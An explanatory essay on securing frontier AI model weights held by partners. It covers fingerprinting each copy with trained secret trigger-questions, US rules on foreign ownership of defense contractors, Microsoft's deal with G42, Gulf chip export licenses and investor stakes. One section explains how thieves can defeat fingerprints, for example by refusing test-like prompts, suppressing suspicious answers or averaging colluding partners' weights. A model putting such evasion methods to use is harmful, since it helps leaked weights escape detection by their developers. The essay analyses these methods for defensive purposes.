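These cases give the developer very different amounts of control. The table includes some inferences, because the companies have disclosed few of the terms that concern security:

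| Case | Where the copy sits | Who can read the weights | Who vets the staff | What the developer can audit | Can the developer withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers' computers | The researchers and anyone they let in | The researchers' employers, if anyone | Probably nothing | No |
| Mistral's early model | Presumably customers' own machines | At least some of the customers' employees | The customers | Not disclosed | Not after the leak |
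| OpenAI at Microsoft | Microsoft's data centers | Authorized Microsoft staff, in unknown numbers | Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not before 2032 on the public terms |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos | A government supercomputer on a classified network | Probably some administrators | The Department of Energy, through clearances | Not disclosed | Only with the laboratory's help |
| Gemini on customers' premises | The customers' buildings | Nobody at the customer, if the encryption holds | Whoever operates the machines | Whatever the contract lets Google inspect | Partly, by withholding keys or updates |
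| Gemini-based models at Apple | Apple's servers and devices | Apple | Apple | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Los Alamos has the strictest vetting of the six, but OpenAI can probably observe less there than it could at an ordinary data center. A developer that can't inspect a partner or take back its copy can at least try to make any leaked copy traceable to its source.

### Marking each partner's copy

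A developer can give each partner a slightly different version of a model, known as a fingerprinted copy. If a copy turns up somewhere it shouldn't, the developer checks the differences to try to identify which partner received it.

The simplest way to mark each partner's copy is to alter the last digits of some weights in a unique pattern. The changes are too small to affect the model's answers, but they are easy to destroy. Rounding the weights to four bits discards those digits, and a thief may do that just to make the file smaller. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights through further training, can also blur the pattern.

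Marks in the model's behavior are sturdier. Before delivery, the developer trains each copy to give odd answers to a set of secret questions that no ordinary user would ask. The developer can later ask those questions of a model it suspects is stolen. This doesn't require the model file, so the method also works if the thief only lets people send prompts.

Suppose a developer has 40 secret questions. For each partner and each question, it tosses a coin to decide whether that partner's copy will learn the odd answer. One partner's copy learns 20 odd answers and then leaks, and the thief's fine-tuning makes it forget four. The leaked model still agrees with that partner's list on 36 of the 40 questions. An innocent partner's list would agree on about 20, and the chance of it agreeing on 36 or more is about 1 in 11 million. With 100 innocent partners, the chance that any of them would match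 that well is about 1 in 100,000. But if the model forgot all 20 answers, it would match the guilty partner's list no better than anyone else's.

Research from 2025 suggests that such marks can survive ordinary use. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues taught a version of Llama with 8 billion weights 24,576 secret questions and answers without making it noticeably less useful. Many of these marks remained after standard fine-tuning. Rounding should also damage marks in a model's behavior less than marks in the digits of its weights, because rounding is meant to preserve behavior. Mensch described the Miqu file as quantised and watermarked, so Mistral's mark either survived the rounding or was added afterward.

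A fingerprint is much harder to protect from a thief who is looking for it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, also from 2025, Nasery and a different group of colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods and got around all of them while keeping the models useful. A thief who hosts a stolen model can hide the fingerprint from the developer without removing it from the weights, for example by refusing prompts that look like tests or by suppressing an answer when the model gives it an unusually high probability.

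Two partners could also work together. Comparing their files would show them where the weights differ, and so where to look for the marks. Averaging the two sets of weights may weaken both partners' marks. The developer can respond by using many more marks and giving some of them to several partners, so that two colluding partners still have marks in common. This is one reason Nasery, Hayase and colleagues wanted to be able to fit thousands of marks in a model.

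Even a mark that nobody can remove is useful only if the developer can test the stolen copy. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the copy appears in public and an 80 percent chance that the mark is still readable. The developer would trace 24 percent of thefts. The chance that the copy appears in public is close to 100 percent if a hobbyist posts the model online, but close to zero if a foreign intelligence service runs it in a closed building, so fingerprinting would hardly deter such a service.

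A mark also identifies the partner without showing who there was responsible. If 50 people at the partner could read the weights, all 50 remain suspects, along with any hacker who got into the partner's network. Investigators would need the partner's logs to narrow the list. The developer could give each site or team a separate version, but it would have to train, test and keep track of all of them.

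Fingerprinting therefore puts more pressure on the partner than on the thief. A company that expects a leak to be traced to it has a reason to limit how many of its people can access the file and to monitor those who can. Identifying the source does not recover a leaked copy. Mensch announced the source of the Miqu leak within days, but the model remained in circulation.

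## Foreign ownership of partners: how the United States limits it

The owners of a company that hosts a model can endanger the weights without accessing the servers themselves. They can tell a vetted data-center manager to hire their preferred security chief, let their own IT department administer the machines, or cut the night guards to save money. These are ordinary business decisions, and everyone who carries them out could pass the background checks that nuclear plants use. Those checks help predict whether employees will misuse their access, but not what the owners will tell them to do.

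The US government has long had to deal with foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) over defense contractors. The main rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to companies that do classified work for the Defense Department. The government wants foreign investment in these companies, so the rules usually let a foreign investor keep its shares but block its access to classified information.

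### What counts as foreign control

An American company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power can come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board, and it counts even if the foreign interest has not used it.

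A company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The form has nine questions:

| Subject | What the company must disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Shareholders | Any foreign person with 5 percent or more of any class of stock |
| Foreign holdings | Any foreign business of which the company owns 10 percent or more |
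| Directors and managers | Any who are foreign persons |
| Control | Any foreign power over appointments or decisions, "whether or not exercised" |
| Agreements | Any contract or arrangement with a foreign person |
| Debt | Any debt or obligation to a foreign person |
| Income | 5 percent or more from one foreign source, or 15 percent or more from all of them |
| Outside roles | Any manager who also works for, advises or represents a foreign person |
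| Anything else | Other facts that suggest foreign control or influence |

These questions come from the May 2025 edition. The government revised the form in February 2026, according to GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026).

A company that answers "yes" must then answer much more detailed questions. It has to name every foreign supplier whose software, parts or services it uses for government contracts, and every foreign firm that provides its IT or recruiting. It must also explain what collateral it has pledged to foreign lenders and whether those lenders could take operational control. The lender questions matter for data-center companies, which often borrow heavily to build. A lender that can take over the site after a missed payment may pose a greater risk than a shareholder with 6 percent.

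DCSA weighs eight factors together, so no percentage of foreign ownership is decisive by itself. Three concern past conduct: espionage against American targets, unauthorized transfers of technology, and compliance with American laws and contracts. DCSA also considers how sensitive the information is, how large the foreign stake is and who ultimately holds it, whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company, and what security agreements the United States has with the foreign country involved. The last factor is any other sign that foreigners could influence the company.

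A cleared company must tell DCSA when it enters talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. A new applicant under FOCI cannot receive classified information until it has adopted protective measures. An existing contractor can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk.

### From a board resolution to a voting trust

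Where the foreign influence does not come from shares, DCSA may have the company renegotiate a loan, find other customers, or physically separate its classified work from the rest. For foreign shareholders it has five standard remedies. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out when each applies, though the agency adapts the terms to each company:

| Remedy | When it may be enough | Who joins the board | What the foreign owner can still decide | What the company may handle |
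| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a seat | Nobody | How to vote its shares | No special limit |
| Security control agreement | The owner does not control the company but is entitled to a seat | The owner's representative and at least one cleared American outsider | How to vote its shares, with a voice in business decisions | No special limit |
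| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three cleared American outsiders, one or two cleared American officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | Business matters, but without a majority on the board | The most sensitive categories may need special approval |
| Proxy agreement | The same | Three cleared Americans who vote the owner's shares, and directors they elect | Sale of major assets, pledges of stock, mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy | No special limit |
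| Voting trust | The same | Three cleared American trustees, and directors they elect | The same as under a proxy agreement | No special limit |

A board resolution is mainly a promise by the company's directors. They name the foreign shareholder, describe its shares, and certify that it does not need classified information and will not get any. They confirm every year that the resolution is still effective. This is reasonable when the shareholder has no representative on the board and no way to appoint one.

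The two security agreements allow the foreign owner to have representatives on the company's board, but require outside directors to monitor them. These outside directors must be US citizens living in the country, hold a clearance at the company's level, and have no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. They form a Government Security Committee with the cleared officers on the board, and the owner's representatives cannot join it. The committee's chairman must agree to the choice of security officer, so the owner cannot choose one alone. Under a special security agreement, the outside directors must also outnumber the owner's, according to slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association.

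Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, the foreign owner keeps the profits and a say in a few events that would transform or end the company. The two differ legally in that trustees take title to the shares, whereas proxy holders only vote them. Both require that the company be able to survive without its owner's money and organization, which would be hard for a data-center company whose parent writes its management software.

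The limits on information depend on how much control the foreign owner keeps. A wholly foreign-owned company can handle top-secret material under a proxy agreement, because the agreement removes the owner's control. The company may need special approval to handle the same material under a special security agreement, which leaves much of that control in place.

### Networks, visits and yearly reviews

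An owner with no seat on the security committee could still learn a lot through a shared email system. Companies under any of the last four remedies therefore need a technology control plan, which limits what foreign employees and visitors can access. The plan can require distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas.

Foreign-owned companies may also need an electronic communications plan. The company gives DCSA a diagram of its networks that shows which ones it shares with its owner and how it separates the others, including remote administration, maintenance and email servers. This would be the most important document for a company that hosts model weights. If the owner's engineers can log in to install updates, they may be able to read a server's memory regardless of who sits on the company's board.

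DCSA can also ask for a plan covering services that the company and its owner provide to each other, such as software support. It can ask for another covering location, because a cleared company generally cannot share premises with its foreign parent. A similar rule for competitors would have kept Claude out of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok.

DCSA meets the Government Security Committee at least once a year to review how the arrangement is working. The committee's chairman also sends DCSA an annual report, which must describe any violations and what the company did about them. Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts expire after five years.

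### One 30 percent stake, three remedies

Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns 30 percent of an American data-center company that wants to run an AI model on a classified system for the Defense Department.

In the first version, the fund has no seat on the board, which would be unusual for so large a stake. In DCSA's examples, a shareholder with 10 percent has no seat, while one with 25 percent has one. The fund might lack a seat because its shares are nonvoting, as Meta's are in Scale AI. If its shares do carry votes, the number of directors it can elect depends on the company's voting rules. Cumulative voting lets a shareholder put all its votes behind a few candidates. On a nine-member board, more than 10 percent of the votes then guarantees one seat and more than 20 percent guarantees two, so a fund with 30 percent could elect two directors.

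If the fund cannot elect a board member, a board resolution may be enough. DCSA could still ask for more because a foreign government owns the shares.

In the second version, the fund may appoint one director, and the usual remedy is a security control agreement. The director can vote on where to build and what rent to charge but cannot sit on the committee that oversees the classified system. He would probably still see ordinary business information, such as how many chips each customer has ordered. A defense agency might not mind this, but an AI developer might, because a large order could reveal when the developer plans to train its next model.

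In the third version, the fund has effective control with the same 30 percent. This could happen if thousands of small investors hold the other shares, or if a shareholder agreement lets the fund choose the chief executive. A special security agreement would then give the fund one or two seats on a board otherwise made up of cleared Americans. The company could do work classified as secret, but it may need a finding that its access serves the national interest before it can handle top-secret information, communications security or nuclear weapons data. A separate federal law restricts defense contracts involving such information when a foreign government controls the company, unless the department grants a waiver.

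Under a proxy agreement, three Americans would vote the fund's shares instead. DCSA's standard terms let only the proxy holders elect the other directors. That suits a company with a single foreign parent, but other investors own 70 percent of this one, so DCSA would need to adapt the terms.

### How much depends on the company's word

Companies supply most of the information DCSA relies on. A company fills in Standard Form 328 itself, and the annual compliance report comes from a member of its board. If someone reports a security violation, the company makes the first inquiry and reports to DCSA if that inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise.

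In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that some contractors had gone several months without reporting foreign business transactions. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before protective measures were in place. The government has since reorganized the responsible agency and rewritten the rules, so these findings may not describe current practice, but it still relies on companies to report such transactions.

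The government has ways to check. It requires companies to submit supporting documents with the form, including shareholder agreements, lists of owners and securities filings. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees have a duty to enforce the agreement, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its clearance and therefore its classified business.

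These checks should work fairly well against carelessness or an owner that invests openly. They are weaker against a government that hides behind other shareholders, because the company's managers may not know who is behind a fund. The form includes a question about shares held in a nominee's name, but the company can report only what it has found out.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

DCSA's remedies would not apply to a data center in Abu Dhabi, because a company normally has to be organized under American law and located in the United States to get a clearance. Microsoft therefore needed a different arrangement in April 2024, when it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

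The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 had also come under scrutiny for alleged ties to blacklisted Chinese companies. Before Microsoft invested, G42 agreed with the US government to divest from China and switch to American technology, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. His position resembled that of a foreign investor's director under a security control agreement, since he represented a minority shareholder and the Emirati side kept control.

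The safeguards are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between two companies. They drafted it in consultation with both governments. According to Microsoft (2025), it requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer and checks on customers.

Microsoft executives disclosed some of the terms in interviews with Reuters for *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. By its own account, it could seize G42's assets in many countries. G42 also promised not to let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. At the time, the companies had not published the security measures, and the Republican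 chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing.

Arbitration in London is an advantage over a lawsuit in Abu Dhabi, but Microsoft would first have to discover a breach and then choose to punish a company that it partly owns and does business with. Microsoft holds the power to impose these penalties, even though the US government has more at stake in some breaches.

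Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could include exporting model weights. He thought encrypting weights in use was at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted access.

In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. If those models run there, copies of their weights must be there too. It is less certain that Claude was running there, because Anthropic announced only later that month that Claude would run in Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft may have been sending Claude's prompts to another cloud. An American company can run a site without most of the staff being American. Microsoft described its team in the UAE as almost 1,000 employees and related staff of 40 nationalities.

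### Chip licenses and the Gulf campuses

The US government influenced these sites most through export licenses for chips. In December 2024 it approved shipments to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE (Nair, *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*, 2024). In September 2025 it let Microsoft ship chips equivalent to another 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Microsoft said that the licenses came with strict security conditions but did not list them. A Microsoft executive told Semafor that the company had to "meet cybersecurity and physical security" requirements (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025).

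Much larger sites are planned. During President Trump's 2025 visit, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are helping to build Stargate UAE, a major data-center project there.

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on the UAE, which had helped the United States in its war with Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, can now bring advanced chips into the UAE without a license. G42 and Core42 can do so until April 6, 2027, according to *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (EnterpriseAM, 2026).

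The change removed a chance for the government to demand better security before approving more chips. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote that it was unclear what the United States had received in return (*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*).

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejects the idea that security will slip. He says in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) that Core42 will keep its "regulated technology environment", which includes physical safeguards against chip diversion and controls on system access. He has a good reason to keep that promise until April, when his company may need Washington's approval again. Outsiders cannot judge from his description how well the safeguards work.

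G42 and Core42 can also keep their status by becoming American companies, but the rule does not define what that means. Export-control experts had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming American might mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority of the shares to an American company, or putting sensitive parts of the business under American control with a separate board.

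Incorporating in the United States would change little by itself, because the FOCI rules exist to cover companies that are American on paper but answer to a foreign owner. A G42 incorporated in Delaware but still controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, would meet the FOCI definition if it did classified work. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for majority American ownership. Majority American ownership would go further than incorporation, though it would still matter who chose the managers. A separate board for the sensitive parts of the company would come closest to a special security agreement.

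The Trump administration's independence in enforcing these limits is also disputed. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats called this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denied there was one.

American ownership would also leave the machines in the Gulf, where they can be attacked. Two Amazon facilities in the UAE were struck in March 2026, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. If a strike wrecked a building that held model weights, the developer would have to rely on disk encryption already in place to keep them from being stolen.

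### Gulf money in AI developers

Gulf funds also own parts of the developers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Anthropic's other known investors include Qatar's sovereign fund and vehicles linked to two more Abu Dhabi groups, Mubadala and IHC. Anthropic's October prospectus does not list their stakes because none reaches 5 percent, the level at which disclosure is required. Existing investors expect Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. A stake just under 5 percent would then be worth roughly $75 billion to $87 billion.

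Standard Form 328 also uses a 5 percent threshold, but its instructions cover investors from the same country whose combined stake reaches that level. Two Emirati funds with 3 percent each could therefore be absent from a prospectus and still matter to DCSA. The company would also have to disclose its contracts with them. This disclosure is useful when one country is a developer's shareholder, customer and landlord at once, because its influence may be greater than any one stake would give it.

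A small shareholder normally gets no access to weights, and nothing indicates that these funds have sought any. RAND still asks companies at SL4 to vet their investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller investments. It would not necessarily review a developer that rents computers from a company that is already foreign-owned.

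The main arrangements differ in how much outsiders can learn about them:

| Arrangement | What is public | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FOCI agreement with a defense contractor | The rules and sample agreements, but usually not the company's own terms | DCSA, which can take away the clearance |
| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | The subjects it covers and some of the penalties | Microsoft, through arbitration in London |
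| Microsoft's chip licenses for the UAE | The number and type of chips, but few of the security conditions | The Commerce Department |
| The July 2026 export rule | The text of the rule | The Commerce Department |
| Gulf stakes in Anthropic | Some investors' names, but not their stakes | CFIUS, for the deals it reviews |

### The gap outside classified contracts

DCSA currently examines foreign ownership only when a contractor needs classified information (McGuireWoods, 2026), and most copies of frontier weights have no connection to classified work. Core42, for example, is expanding a New York site from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. If an AI developer put its weights at either site under an ordinary commercial contract, none of the five remedies would apply.

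The Defense Department proposed a rule on May 7, 2026, to narrow this gap. It would require companies with unclassified defense contracts or subcontracts above $5 million to disclose their foreign ties and ultimate owners, and to accept protective measures where DCSA found a risk. The department says foreign adversaries have exploited the lack of such rules to get at sensitive information, intellectual property and critical technologies (quoted in Venable, 2026). Congress had ordered the change in the defense law for fiscal year 2020. Covington (2026) expected a final rule later in 2026.

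The proposal would affect more than 37,000 companies and other organizations, a nearly 20-fold expansion, according to Pillsbury. At one working day per form, the first round of reviews alone would take about 160 person-years. DCSA would have to rely even more on the companies' own answers or concentrate on the few companies that look dangerous.

It is uncertain how much this would help with AI. The proposal generally leaves out commercial contracts, so a standard subscription to a commercial model might well fall outside it, though Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026) notes that such contracts are not categorically exempt. The rule would protect the government's information, and a developer's weights would benefit only if a covered contractor held them.

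A developer cannot ask the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to examine its cloud provider for foreign ownership, because a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the company and need it to handle classified information.

Export controls on chips do not cover the model weights that run on them. In 2024 Reuters found no American regulation restricting the export of AI models. The Biden administration issued one in January 2025 that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

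### What a developer can get by contract

A developer can copy much of the FOCI system into its contract with a host. It can ask the questions on Standard Form 328, require notice when the host starts talks with a new investor, and reserve the right to remove its weights before a sale closes. It can also forbid the host's owners to administer the machines remotely, and ask for a network diagram as evidence. With a foreign host, it could follow Microsoft's example and insist on arbitration in a third country, along with a guarantee from the parent company to help it collect any award.

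The same terms can cover domestic owners, who fall outside the government's rules. Elon Musk's control of SpaceX raises no FOCI question, but he also controls one of Anthropic's competitors. A host with a site devoted to one developer could put that site in a separate subsidiary and give independent directors authority over its security. This would be a private version of a special security agreement. A smaller host that needs the business might accept this arrangement, but Amazon or Google would have little reason to.

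A private contract cannot provide security clearances, criminal penalties for false answers to the government, or the power to block a sale. The developer must also find out for itself who is behind an investor. DCSA can draw on what American intelligence agencies know about a fund in Abu Dhabi or Singapore, while a developer may have little more than the host's questionnaire and its own investigators' findings.
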